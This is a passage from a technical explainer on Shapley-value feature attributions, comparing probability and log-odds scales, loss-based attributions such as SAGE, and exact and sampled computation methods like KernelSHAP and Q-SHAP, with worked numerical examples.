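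The differences remain after averaging over many cases. When the two features had standard deviations of 5 and 1, the first feature's overall importance was 5 times the second's in log-odds, 6.4 times in probability and 6.3 times for the decision. Ranking features by average absolute attribution therefore favours widely varying features more for probability and the decision than for log-odds.

Kumar and Chandran conclude that analysts should explain the output the model is used for, which is the decision if a bank accepts or rejects applications and the probability if it estimates default rates. The exact formulas cover only two independent normal features, but the dependence on the scale is general. Explaining the decision has a drawback, which follows from their formula. When a tiny change in the inputs takes an applicant across the cutoff, the value for the full coalition jumps from 0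 to 1, and each of the two attributions jumps by 0.5, or by 1/d with d features. So two almost identical applicants on either side of the cutoff can get very different explanations, although their scores and score attributions are nearly the same.

### Redundant and joint evidence

The choice between probability and log-odds matters most when probabilities are close to 0 or 1, where the logistic curve is almost flat. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Julien Delaunay tested both scales on language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The features were the words of the input. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, deleted some of these words and recorded how the answer changed. The log-odds version used the same model calls but limited the probabilities to between 0.0001 and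 0.9999 before converting them, because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite.

The first test used 60 pairs of sentences, where the task was to judge whether one followed from the other, and 40 artificial emergency-room notes. Delaunay removed the words each explanation ranked highest and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. A larger fall means the model relied more on those words. When he measured the fall in probability, the probability version did better for all six decision models, by 0.001 to 0.014. When he measured it in log-odds, the log-odds version did about 1% better. Neither difference was statistically significant, so each scale had at most a small advantage on its own measure.

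The second test used planted rules, for which the right explanation is known. The notes described minor complaints, and the question told the model to classify a note as an emergency if it contained certain code words, such as "saffron". OR rules required any one of two or three words, and AND rules required two words together. Delaunay explained only cases where the model had followed the rule. Both versions of KernelSHAP found the code words almost equally well, with 96% to 99% precision on these rules.

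Single-word attributions cannot distinguish the two types of rule, because they divide the credit equally between the code words in both cases. Delaunay therefore also computed interactions between pairs of the five highest-ranked words. A negative interaction means the words are redundant, as in an OR rule, and a positive one means they work jointly, as in an AND rule. The table shows how often the interactions recovered the planted rule, over about 80 evaluations of each type of rule.

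| Planted rule | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 87.7% | 97.5% |
| Any of three words | 82.5% | 96.3% |
| Both of two words | 100% | 91.1% |

The advantage on OR rules arises because the logistic curve is nearly flat at the top. One code word is enough to take the probability close to 1, so a second can hardly raise it. In one of Delaunay's illustrations, removing one of two redundant cues lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Interactions are also smaller on the probability scale. Suppose one code word gives log-odds of 4, two give 6 and three give 7. When the third word is present, the interaction between the other two is 7 − 6 − 6 + 4 = −1 in log-odds, but only about −0.014 in probability. A redundant pair is therefore hard to tell from a pair of irrelevant words on the probability scale.

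With an AND rule, the probability stays near 0 until both code words are present, and tiny differences near 0 become large in log-odds. A change from 0.001 to 0.0002 makes no practical difference, but it lowers the log-odds by 1.6. The limit of 0.0001 also distorts the log-odds, because it treats all smaller probabilities as equal. On the probability scale, these fluctuations nearly vanish, leaving a jump from about 0 to about 1 when the second word appears.

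But the logistic curve is symmetric, so log-odds magnify small differences near 1 just as much as near 0. This helps only if the differences reflect real evidence. They apparently did on the OR rules, since a second code word made the model more certain, but on the AND rules they were mostly noise. Saturation alone doesn't guarantee a benefit. When Delaunay repeated the test on an ordinary language model, Qwen3.5-4B, the model's probabilities on OR rules were just as close to 1, but log-odds gave no advantage.

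The mixed results in the first test fit this account. The logistic curve is nearly straight in the middle of its range, so both scales tend to rank words in a similar order there. Nearer the ends, using log-odds can help or hurt. On one yes-or-no version of the sentence task, many coalitions had probabilities near 0. Removing the words ranked highest using log-odds lowered the probability by 0.497, compared with 0.563 for those ranked highest using probability.

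Delaunay suggests finding the important words first, then computing the interaction of each pair with all other words removed, which takes four model calls per pair. A negative result points to redundant words, whose interactions are clearer in log-odds. If the result is positive, the words probably act jointly, and their interactions are clearer in probability. The sign distinguished the two types correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, but he tested it on the pairs he had planted. In practice, an analyst would first have to find the right pair.

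### Can people read log-odds?

The main argument for log-odds is that they measure evidence independently of the starting probability. In the form of Bayes' rule that credit analysts use, the log-odds of default after seeing a borrower's record equal the log-odds beforehand plus the "weight of evidence" in the record. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of information that raises a default probability from 10% to 20%. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the weight of evidence is ln 2.25 ≈ 0.81. Evidence of the same weight would raise a probability of 50% to 69%. Traditional credit scorecards, which add up points for each characteristic, rely on this property.

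Shapley values fit this scale especially well in simple models. Naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent within each class, adds one log-odds contribution per feature. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows that with two classes and a suitable reference distribution, these contributions differ from the Shapley values only by a shift that is the same for every individual. But in general, Shapley values of a model's log-odds are not weights of evidence, partly because averaging log-odds gives a different result from averaging probabilities and then taking the log-odds.

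The main argument against log-odds is that most people think in probabilities and convert badly between the two. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024), describe two people, Alice and Bob, with predicted risks of 10% and 25%. Both learn that raising a feature by one unit adds 1.61 to their log-odds, which multiplies their odds by five. Alice's risk rises to 36% and Bob's to 63%. If the cutoff for high risk is 50%, this change makes Bob high-risk but not Alice, which neither could easily have worked out from the number 1.61.

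To test whether experts do better, Dervovic and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan Chase, and analysed the answers of 36. Participants saw the coefficients of two small models, an example input and both predicted probabilities, then predicted how a change in one feature would affect each probability. One model was a logistic regression, and the other was a linearised version that replaces the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1. Participants did not know what kind of models they were.

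Participants were slightly better at predicting the direction of the change for the linearised model than for the logistic model, with a success rate 3 to 16 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval). For the size of the change, the success rate was 23 to 50 points higher, and the most common answer for the logistic model was "don't know". Even so, most participants said neither model was easier to use, and only one preferred the logistic model.

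The study shows that even specialists struggle to convert log-odds into probabilities in their heads, at least when nobody tells them the formula. It did not test Shapley attributions or show that people understand probability attributions well. A probability attribution can't be carried over from one person to another, because one unit of the feature changes the probability by 26 percentage points for Alice and 38 for Bob. The change in log-odds is the same for both, but the reader has to convert it into a probability.

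Dervovic and colleagues would avoid the conversion by changing the model. Their linearised version computes the probability as 1/2 + f/5.2, cut off at 0 and 1, so a coefficient of 1.61 always adds 31 percentage points between the cutoffs. If every coalition stays within that range, dividing the output attributions by 5.2 gives exact probability attributions. On a range of credit and bankruptcy datasets, the change only slightly reduced the models' ability to rank cases. But it rounds any risk below about 7% to 0 and any above about 93% to 1. It rounded about 80% of two of the more flexible models' predictions on a dataset from the lender Lending Club. The simpler explanation is also accurate only if a lender uses the linearised model.

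For someone who has to act on a single case, a reasonable compromise is to compute the attributions on the probability scale and report the starting probability alongside them. Log-odds are more useful to specialists who compare evidence across many cases.

### More than two classes

A model with three or more classes returns a probability for each, so a single log-odds no longer describes the prediction. Analysts usually explain each class separately against all the others. When they explain probabilities, each feature's attributions add up to zero across the classes, because the probabilities always sum to 1. But adding the attributions to the baseline one at a time can take a class's probability below 0. If they explain each class's log-odds instead, the probabilities at these intermediate steps may not sum to 1.

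*Explaining a Probabilistic Prediction on the Simplex with Shapley Compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by attributing the whole set of probabilities at once. The simplex is the set of all lists of probabilities that sum to 1. The method uses a form of addition designed for such lists, which multiplies the probabilities class by class and then rescales the products to sum to 1. For example, if the baseline is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and a feature contributes (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), the products are all 0.1, and rescaling gives one third for each class. A contribution of one third for each class would leave the baseline unchanged.

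A Shapley composition is the Shapley value computed with this addition and a matching form of averaging, which applies weights as powers instead of multiplying by them. Each feature's contribution is a list of probabilities, and combining all the contributions with the baseline gives the model's prediction. Noé and colleagues prove that this is the only attribution that satisfies the simplex versions of linearity, symmetry and the sum property. With two classes it is equivalent to ordinary Shapley values of the log-odds, so the method extends the log-odds scale and also magnifies small differences between probabilities near 0.

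In one demonstration, a classifier gave an iris flower a probability of 0.83 of being versicolor, 0.16 of being virginica and 0.01 of being setosa. The contributions had strengths of 1.27 for petal width, 1.02 for petal length, 0.36 for sepal width and 0.28 for sepal length. Petal length had almost no effect for or against virginica, so it mainly favoured versicolor over setosa. This would have been harder to see in three separate explanations, one per class.

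So far the method has been demonstrated only in small examples, on flowers and handwritten digits. Its estimation algorithm assumes independent features and slows down as the number of features grows. With more than four classes, one picture cannot show everything, so the analyst has to either choose which groups of classes to compare or read a bar chart for each feature.

An engineer who knows the true class can avoid these complications by explaining the loss. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. It is a single number however many classes there are, so ordinary Shapley values can divide it among the features.

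## Defining the loss when some features are missing

With a single reference sample, each coalition gives one prediction and therefore one loss. With several, each coalition gives several predictions, and an analyst can either average the losses of these predictions or compute the loss of their average. Because the loss is non-linear, the two results usually differ, and so do the attributions. Researchers and software packages use the term "loss attribution" for both.

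### The average loss and the loss of the average

Let $f_r(S)$ be the model's output when the features outside S come from reference sample r, and let $\bar f(S)$ be the average of these outputs over all R reference samples. For a loss ℓ and a label y, the two games are

$$v_{\text{average loss}}(S) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \ell\big(f_r(S),\, y\big), \qquad v_{\text{loss of average}}(S) = \ell\big(\bar f(S),\, y\big)$$

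The games have the same value once every feature is known, because all R predictions are then the same, but they start from different baselines. With no features known, the average loss is what a person would incur on average if given the prediction for a randomly chosen reference sample. The loss of the average is what the person would incur if given the average prediction.

Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function's values is never smaller than the function's value at the average. Squared error and log loss are both convex in the raw output, so the average loss is never smaller than the loss of the average. For squared error, splitting each error $y - f_r$ into $(y - \bar f) + (\bar f - f_r)$ gives the exact gap. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from the average sum to zero:

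$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} (y - f_r)^2 = (y - \bar f)^2 + \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} (f_r - \bar f)^2$$

The last term is the variance of the prediction across the reference samples.

For example, take the model $f = x_1 + x_2$, the point (1, 1) with label 2, and the reference samples (0, −1) and (0, 1).

| Known features | Predictions | Average loss | Loss of the average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1 and 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
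| feature 1 | 0 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| feature 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| both | 2 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the average-loss game, feature 1 lowers the loss by 3 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, so its attribution is −2. Feature 2 lowers it by 4 or by 2, so its attribution is −3. In the loss-of-average game, each feature lowers the loss by 3 or by 1, so each has an attribution of −2.

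Shapley values are linear, so the average-loss attributions are the loss-of-average attributions plus the Shapley values of the variance. The variance's Shapley values are 0 for feature 1, because it has the same value in both reference samples, and −1 for feature 2, because including it removes all of the variance.

The variance doesn't depend on the label, so feature 2 gets this extra −1 even when it makes the prediction worse. If the label were 0, both features would move the prediction away from it. The attributions would be +2 and +2 in the loss-of-average game, but +2 and +1 in the average-loss game.

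Learning a feature can also increase the variance. With the reference samples (−1, 1) and (1, −1), the two features cancel, so both predictions are 0. Once either feature is known, the predictions are 0 and 2.

### Averaging log-odds or probabilities

Sudjianto and Burakov show in their work on credit scoring that it matters whether we average before or after a non-linear transform, even without a loss. Suppose that, given what a lender knows about an applicant, the log-odds of default are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Averaging the log-odds gives 2. Averaging the corresponding probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, gives 0.74, which is equivalent to log-odds of only 1.05.

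Sudjianto and Burakov prove that averaging the model's probabilities gives the right measure of evidence if those probabilities are correct and the missing features are drawn from their distribution given the known ones. Converting the average probability to log-odds then gives the log-odds of default given the known features alone, and the Shapley values divide the weight of evidence in the applicant's record. Averaging the log-odds instead, as TreeSHAP does, generally gives a different division, even if the classifier is perfect.

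With a known outcome, the same two possibilities give three different log losses:

| | If the applicant defaults | If the applicant repays |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two losses | 0.356 | 2.356 |
| Loss of the average log-odds | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| Loss of the average probability | 0.300 | 1.351 |

The average of the losses is the largest in both columns, as Jensen's inequality implies. It exceeds the loss of the average log-odds by 0.229 whatever the outcome, because the label appears only in a term that is linear in the log-odds, and that term cancels in the difference. It exceeds the loss of the average probability by 0.056 if the applicant defaults and by 1.005 if the applicant repays. Anyone who reports the loss of a classifier's average prediction therefore has to specify whether log-odds or probabilities were averaged. The average loss avoids this ambiguity, because each prediction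 has the same log loss on either scale.

Its weakness is that it can become very large for confident models. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give an example with two fair coin flips and a label that is 1 when exactly one of them is heads. A perfect model always gives the true label a probability of 1. If a random flip replaces one of the real ones, the model is still certain but wrong half the time, so its average log loss is infinite. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.5, which has a log loss of 0.69. Boosted trees don't output certainties, but a model that output log-odds of 10 and −10 here would still have an average loss of 5.

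### Which tools use which game

The log-loss option in the SHAP library is based on the average loss. It compares the case being explained with one reference sample at a time, using an approximation called the rescale rule, and averages the results. The baseline is the average loss of the reference samples' predictions, scored against the explained case's label. SHAP's *Explaining the Loss of a Tree Model*, a short demonstration notebook, therefore treats the baseline as a function of the label instead of a single number. For the ten people in the demonstration, the attributions plus the baseline for each person's label matched the model's log loss to within one millionth.

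With the 100 training borrowers from the loan example as background data, the baseline is 0.74 for a borrower who defaults and 1.14 for one who repays. The calculation doesn't use those 100 borrowers' own outcomes, so the baseline isn't the model's average loss on the background data. The difference in baselines matters when an analyst compares attributions for defaulters and repayers.

Path-dependent methods naturally give the loss of the average prediction. They average each tree's output separately, using the training counts, so an ensemble has one averaged output per coalition and no set of complete predictions whose losses could be averaged. *Fast Calculation of Feature Contributions in Boosting Trees* (Jiang, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) uses an algorithm called Q-SHAP to compute path-dependent attributions of the squared error, which SHAP doesn't support.

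You can't reliably infer the game from a method's name. Covert, Lundberg and Lee, in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020), define "LossSHAP" using the loss of the averaged prediction, although SHAP's own log-loss option averages losses. They define SAGE, a method for whole datasets, in the same way. But Sarpong and Commey write SAGE's formula with the averaging outside the loss, which, read literally, is the average-loss game. Checking the formula is safer, as is comparing the baseline with the loss of the average prediction.

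### SAGE: loss attributions for a whole dataset

SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) measures how much each feature contributes to a model's accuracy over a whole dataset. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, first define a restricted model $f_S$, which is the average prediction given the known features. The value of a coalition is the amount by which it reduces the expected loss, compared with always predicting the average:

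$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big], \qquad f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The outer averages run over the cases in the dataset and their labels. SAGE values are the Shapley values of this game, so they sum to the model's total improvement over the average prediction. A positive SAGE value means that the feature lowers the loss, which is the opposite of the sign convention for the loss attributions above.

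Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's SAGE value is the average of its loss-of-average attributions over all cases, with the sign reversed. An analyst can therefore split each case's loss among the features and then average the results. *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) does this with the Poisson deviance, a loss for models that predict counts.

If only the overall values matter, Covert and colleagues' sampling algorithm is much cheaper:

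1. Compute the model's average prediction over the dataset.
2. Draw a random case with its label, and a random order of the features. Start from the loss of the average prediction for that label.
3. Add the features one at a time in that order. After each addition, fill in the missing features m times, average the m predictions and compute the loss.
4. Credit each drop in the loss to the feature just added, and count each rise against it.
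5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for n cases, and average each feature's credits.

Each case contributes only one order of the features, which is far too little to explain that case but enough when averaging over many cases. Covert and colleagues needed 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations to get the same SAGE values by explaining cases individually. They acknowledge that accepting less accurate individual explanations would narrow the difference, although those explanations would then be of little use on their own.

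The variance of the estimates falls in proportion to 1/n, so the algorithm can report confidence intervals as it runs. Covert and colleagues suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the difference between the highest and lowest values.

Increasing n doesn't correct for a small m. With m independent draws, the expected squared error of the averaged prediction is too high by the variance divided by m, which moves the result towards the average-loss game. In the two-feature example, the correct reductions in loss are 2 and 2, but with m = 1 the algorithm would converge to 1.5 and 2.5. These differ from the average-loss game's 2 and 3 because the algorithm always starts from the exact average prediction. Covert and colleagues used a fixed set of 512 background samples for most of their datasets.

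SAGE was tested by retraining models on thousands of random subsets of features from five datasets, then measuring how well the total importance of the features in each subset predicted the retrained model's performance. SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets, but beat the next best method by at most 0.002. Removing one feature at a time and retraining did badly on the datasets with many features, because other features could usually make up for the missing one. Unlike simpler methods, SAGE also accounts for features that are useful only in combination.

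### Why average output attributions don't measure accuracy

A common way to rank features over a dataset is to average the absolute values of their output attributions. This shows how far each feature moves the predictions, but not whether it moves them towards the truth. For example, suppose two independent features each equal 1 or −1 with equal probability. The label equals feature 1, but a badly trained model predicts $x_1 + x_2$, even though feature 2 carries no information about the label.

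| Measure | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute output attribution | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| SAGE value, squared error | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average-loss attribution, sign reversed | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The output attributions rank the two features equally. The SAGE values show that feature 1 lowers the loss and feature 2 raises it by the same amount. These values sum to 0 because the model's squared error is 1, the same as for always predicting the average.

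The average-loss game does not show that feature 2 harms the model. Feature 2 adds 1 to the error, but knowing its value also removes a variance of 1 from the predictions, so the two effects cancel. This game makes both features look more useful because a randomly chosen person's prediction is easier to beat than the average prediction. In this example, the loss of the average prediction is better for finding features that make a model worse overall.

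A method with SAGE in its name may not use the labels. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) measures the squared distance between the restricted prediction and the model's full prediction. With no features known, this distance averages to the variance of the model's output. In the example above, this method would give each feature a value of 1, as the output attributions do. Covert and colleagues show that, for squared error, this version agrees with SAGE if the model always predicts the true expected label.

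### Choosing the background data

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* shows how much the choice of background data can matter, using a neural network that predicts whether people will die within fifteen years. With the general population as the background, a 74-year-old man's prediction depended heavily on his age and sex. With other older men as the background, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less and his physical activity mattered much more. Chen, Lundberg and Lee recommend grouping people by meaningful characteristics that they can't change, such as age and sex, and using each person's own group as the background.

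The same choice affects loss attributions because it changes the baseline loss. If the man died within fifteen years, the general population's lower predicted risks would give a high baseline loss, and his age would get credit for reducing it. Other older men have high predicted risks, so using them instead would give a lower baseline loss, and his age would get less credit.

Average-loss attributions depend on the spread of the background data as well as its average. If the reference samples in the two-feature example were (0, −3) and (0, 3), the average prediction would still be 0, and the loss-of-average attributions would still be −2 and −2. But the variance would rise from 1 to 9, and feature 2's average-loss attribution would change from −3 to −11. A few extreme reference samples can therefore dominate the average-loss attributions.

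Replacing the background data with a single average record removes the variance. If the model's output is linear in the features, this gives exactly the loss-of-average attributions. For nonlinear models, the prediction for an average record generally differs from the average prediction, so the result matches neither game. The average record may also describe something impossible, such as a borrower who has missed half a payment.

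An analyst who compares loss attributions over time should keep the background data fixed. Otherwise a change in the attributions could come from a change in the background data rather than in the model's performance.

### Conditional or independent filling

SAGE's definition fills in the missing features with values drawn from their distribution given the known ones. Covert and colleagues justify this by noting that the average of the model's predictions over these values is closer to the full model's prediction, in average squared distance, than any other prediction based only on the known features. Other ways of filling in can therefore exaggerate how much accuracy the model loses when features are missing.

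In practice, their experiments used independent filling, the approach behind interventional attributions. *Efficient SAGE Estimation via Causal Structure Learning* (2023) notes that there is often no way available to sample from the conditional distribution, so it estimates that distribution from the data.

Independent filling creates impossible records, which can distort the loss. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, feature 2 is an exact copy of feature 1, neither is related to the label, and the model predicts $x_1 - x_2$. On real data the prediction is always 0, and the average squared error is 1. Shuffling feature 1 breaks the match between the copies and raises the error to 3, so permutation importance, which measures this rise, gives an irrelevant feature a score of 2. Shapley values give both features a score of 0 here, because the loss rises when one copy becomes known and falls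 by the same amount when the other does. This cancellation depends on the symmetry between the copies.

Conditional filling also gives credit to unused features when the loss is being explained. Suppose the label equals feature 1, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model correctly predicts $x_1$. Feature 2 is a copy of feature 1 that the model doesn't use. With conditional filling, knowing feature 2 reveals feature 1 and removes all of the loss, so both features get a SAGE value of 0.5. With independent filling, feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0.

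Conditional filling therefore shows how informative the features are, not which inputs the model uses. If the model is optimal, each feature's conditional SAGE value for log loss is an average of the information the feature adds about the label, and it can't be negative. Covert and colleagues show that this relationship doesn't hold with independent filling.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) concludes that directly comparing the two versions is not meaningful, because they measure different things. The difference matters for sensitive characteristics such as race. If a model uses postcodes but not race, independent filling gives race a value of zero, even when the postcodes largely reveal it.

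## Computing loss attributions exactly or by sampling

The most direct way to explain a loss is to treat the model and the loss as a single function. For a case with label y, the analyst defines

$$h(z) = \ell\big(f(z),\, y\big)$$

and gives h, instead of the model, to any tool that computes Shapley values for arbitrary functions. Nothing else has to change. Covert and colleagues classify 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, what quantity they explain and how they summarise each feature's effect, and they treat these as three separate choices.

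The label in h is always the label of the case being explained, even when some feature values come from a reference sample. Tools that average the function they are given over background data average h, which gives the average-loss game. To explain the loss of the average prediction, the analyst usually has to write the value function by hand.

With few features, the analyst can evaluate every coalition. For d features, this takes 2<sup>d</sup> model calls per reference sample. With 100 reference samples, that is about 100,000 calls for 10 features and 105 million for 20. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 features. However, a feature that has the same value in the reference and in the explained case can't change the loss, so a reference that differs in only 8 of 30 features needs 256 calls.

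### Permutation sampling

The Shapley value is an average over all orders of the features, so a random sample of orders gives an estimate. For the average-loss game the steps are:

1. Draw a random order of the features and a random reference sample.
2. Compute the loss of the reference sample's prediction, using the explained case's label.
3. Change the features one at a time, in the chosen order, from the reference's values to the explained case's values. Compute the loss after each change.
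4. Attribute each change in the loss to the feature that was just changed.
5. Repeat for M orders and average each feature's results.

Every order ends at the same prediction, so M orders need Md + 1 model calls. With 50 features and 1,000 orders, that is 50,001 calls. Exact computation needs about 10<sup>15</sup> calls for each reference sample, one per coalition.

One reference sample per order is enough here because the average-loss game is an average over reference samples. Estimating the loss of the average prediction requires many reference samples for each coalition, as in SAGE.

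The standard error of an attribution is the standard deviation of the feature's marginal contributions divided by √M. In the additive model from the earlier example, A adds 3 to a baseline output of 0, B subtracts 1, and the label is 2. A lowers the squared error by 3 if it comes first and by 9 if it comes second, so its contributions have a standard deviation of 3. With 100 random orders the standard error is 0.3, and reducing it to 0.03 takes 10,000 orders. The output attributions of the same model have no sampling error, because A always adds 3 and B always subtracts 1. Loss attributions can therefore need far more sampling than output attributions.

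Paired sampling, in which each random order is followed by its reverse, removes much of this error. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that a single order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two features. In any one order, the interaction between two features counts only toward the marginal contribution of whichever comes second. Reversing the order gives it to the other feature, so averaging the two orders gives each feature half, as the Shapley value requires.

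The squared error of an additive model has only pairwise interactions, so one feature order and its reverse are enough to compute the attributions exactly for each reference sample, however many features there are. This works even if the analyst can't see inside the model. It doesn't work in general for log loss, or for models whose raw output contains interactions. A three-way interaction is credited to whichever of the three features comes last, so an order and its reverse give the middle feature none of it, and more pairs are needed to average this out.

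### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates all the attributions together by fitting an additive approximation to the game. It chooses the attributions that minimise

$$\sum_{\varnothing \neq S \subsetneq N} \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)} \Big[v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big]^2$$

while requiring them to sum to v(N) − v(∅). The fraction gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. If the sum includes every coalition, the solution is exactly the Shapley values.

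In the example with A and B, the squared error is 4 with nothing known, 1 with A, 9 with B and 0 with both. The best unconstrained fit is −3 for A and +5 for B, which sum to +2, but the attributions must sum to −4. Because the two coalitions have equal weight, the best fit that meets this constraint subtracts 3 from each feature's value, giving the correct values of −6 and +2.

With many features, KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to their weights, computes the loss for each and solves the least-squares problem for that sample. Mayer and Wüthrich tested it on an additive game with four features, transformed by the exponential function minus 1. The exact attributions were −0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and −0.2 for the untransformed output, and −0.603, 0.119, 0.945 and −0.240 after the transform. They ran KernelSHAP 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes from 256 to 65,536. The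 average bias was negligible, and quadrupling the sample size roughly halved the standard deviation. Mayer and Wüthrich's formula for the standard deviation was already accurate with 256 coalitions.

That formula holds for large samples. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives conditions under which the remaining error is negligible. For a bounded game with d features, sampling a number of coalitions proportional to d(log d)<sup>4</sup> is enough for KernelSHAP, and d(log d)<sup>2</sup> is enough for a variant called LeverageSHAP. Both grow only a little faster than d.

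Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, avoids drawing the same coalition twice, because a repeat gives no new information. This method performed about as well as an existing improved method that allows repeats. Aanes also estimates the sampling error by bootstrapping, or recomputing the attributions on random resamples of the coalitions.

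Mayer and Wüthrich prefer permutation sampling to KernelSHAP when both use paired sampling. Permutation sampling makes it easier to see which attributions are reliable, because each feature's estimate depends only on its own marginal contributions. A feature that isn't involved in any interaction among three or more features gets an exact attribution, even if other features are.

### A formula for linear regression

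Linear regression with squared error needs no sampling. Suppose the model is $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$ and there is one reference sample b. Feature i then adds $a_i = \beta_i(x_i - b_i)$ to the output, whichever other features are known. If the output is t before feature i joins, the loss changes by

$$(y - t - a_i)^2 - (y - t)^2 = a_i\,(2t + a_i - 2y)$$

Only t depends on the order. Each of the other features comes before i in half of all orders, so the average of t is $f(b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} a_j$. Substituting this gives

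$$\phi_i = a_i\Big(2f(b) + \sum_{j} a_j - 2y\Big) = \beta_i(x_i - b_i)\,\big(f(x) + f(b) - 2y\big)$$

because the $a_j$ sum to f(x) − f(b). In the example with A and B, the last bracket is 2 + 0 − 4 = −2, which turns the output attributions of 3 and −1 into −6 and +2. The same derivation works for any additive model, with $a_i$ as the feature's output attribution.

With several reference samples, the average-loss attribution is the average of this expression over all of them:

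$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \beta_i\big(x_i - b_i^{(r)}\big)\big(f(x) + f(b^{(r)}) - 2y\big)$$

For a single reference sample, every feature's output attribution is multiplied by the same number, but this is no longer true after averaging because the multiplier differs between reference samples. In the earlier example with the model $x_1 + x_2$ and two reference samples, the first reference sample gives attributions of −3 and −6, and the second gives −1 and 0. The averages are −2 and −3, matching the earlier calculation from the coalitions.

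The analyst doesn't even have to go through the reference samples for every case. Multiplying out the average gives

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\Big[(x_i - \bar b_i)\big(f(x) + \bar f - 2y\big) - \mathrm{Cov}\big(b_i, f(b)\big)\Big]$$

where $\bar b_i$ and $\bar f$ are averages over the background data, and Cov is the covariance over the same data. These need computing only once. The first part is the loss-of-average attribution, and the covariance part is the attribution of the variance. In the example, the covariance is 0 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2, which accounts for the extra −1 that feature 2 gets in the average-loss game.

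### Q-SHAP: squared error for a tree

Shapley values for the average-loss game are also easy to compute for a single decision tree, whatever the loss. Each combination of known and borrowed values ends in one leaf, so the analyst can replace each leaf's output with its loss for the given label and run interventional TreeSHAP on the new tree.

The path-dependent variant averages over several leaves before applying the loss, so it needs a different method, such as the Q-SHAP algorithm of Jiang and colleagues. Expanding the squared error separates the attribution into two parts:

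$$\phi_i = T_{2,i} - 2y\,T_{1,i}$$

Here $T_{1,i}$ is the feature's ordinary output attribution, which TreeSHAP already computes, and $T_{2,i}$ is its attribution for the squared output. Only $T_{2,i}$ requires a new algorithm.

The path-dependent output is a weighted sum of the leaf values. With no features known, a leaf's weight is the share of training samples that reached it. Learning feature j multiplies the weight of leaf ℓ by a factor $w_j^{\ell}$:

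- If the path to the leaf doesn't test the feature, the factor is 1.
- If the case fails any of the path's tests on the feature, the factor is 0.
- If the case passes them all, the factor is 1 divided by the share of training samples that passed each test, multiplied together.

Let $c_\ell$ be the leaf's value times its starting weight. The output for coalition S and its square are then

$$v(S) = \sum_{\ell} c_\ell \prod_{j \in S} w_j^{\ell}, \qquad v(S)^2 = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{m} c_\ell\, c_m \prod_{j \in S} w_j^{\ell}\, w_j^{m}$$

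The square is a sum over pairs of leaves, so linearity lets the algorithm handle each pair separately. Only the features tested on the pair's two paths matter, and there are at most 2D of these in a tree of depth D. The Shapley weights depend only on the size of the coalition, so the algorithm needs only the total of the products for each size. It can compute these totals without listing the coalitions, because they are the coefficients of the polynomial $\prod_j (1 + w_j^{\ell} w_j^{m} z)$, where j runs over all features on the two paths except the one being explained.

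For a tree with L leaves, the amount of computation per case is proportional to L²D² and doesn't depend on the number of features in the dataset. A full tree of depth 6 has 64 leaves, which form 2,080 pairs, including each leaf paired with itself.

For example, the loan model's second tree tests first for a missed payment and then for high debt. Half of the training borrowers have missed a payment, and 80% of those have high debt. For a borrower with both problems, the factors for the only leaf with a nonzero value are therefore 1/0.5 = 2 for the missed payment and 1/0.8 = 1.25 for the debt.

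| Known features | Output | Squared output | Squared error if the label is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| missed payment | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| debt | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the missed payment, T<sub>1</sub> is 0.45 and T<sub>2</sub> is 0.615, so its loss attribution is 0.615 − 0.9 = −0.285. For the debt, T<sub>1</sub> is 0.15 and T<sub>2</sub> is 0.225, so its loss attribution is 0.225 − 0.3 = −0.075. The two attributions sum to −0.36, the total change in the loss.

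### Boosted trees, one stage at a time

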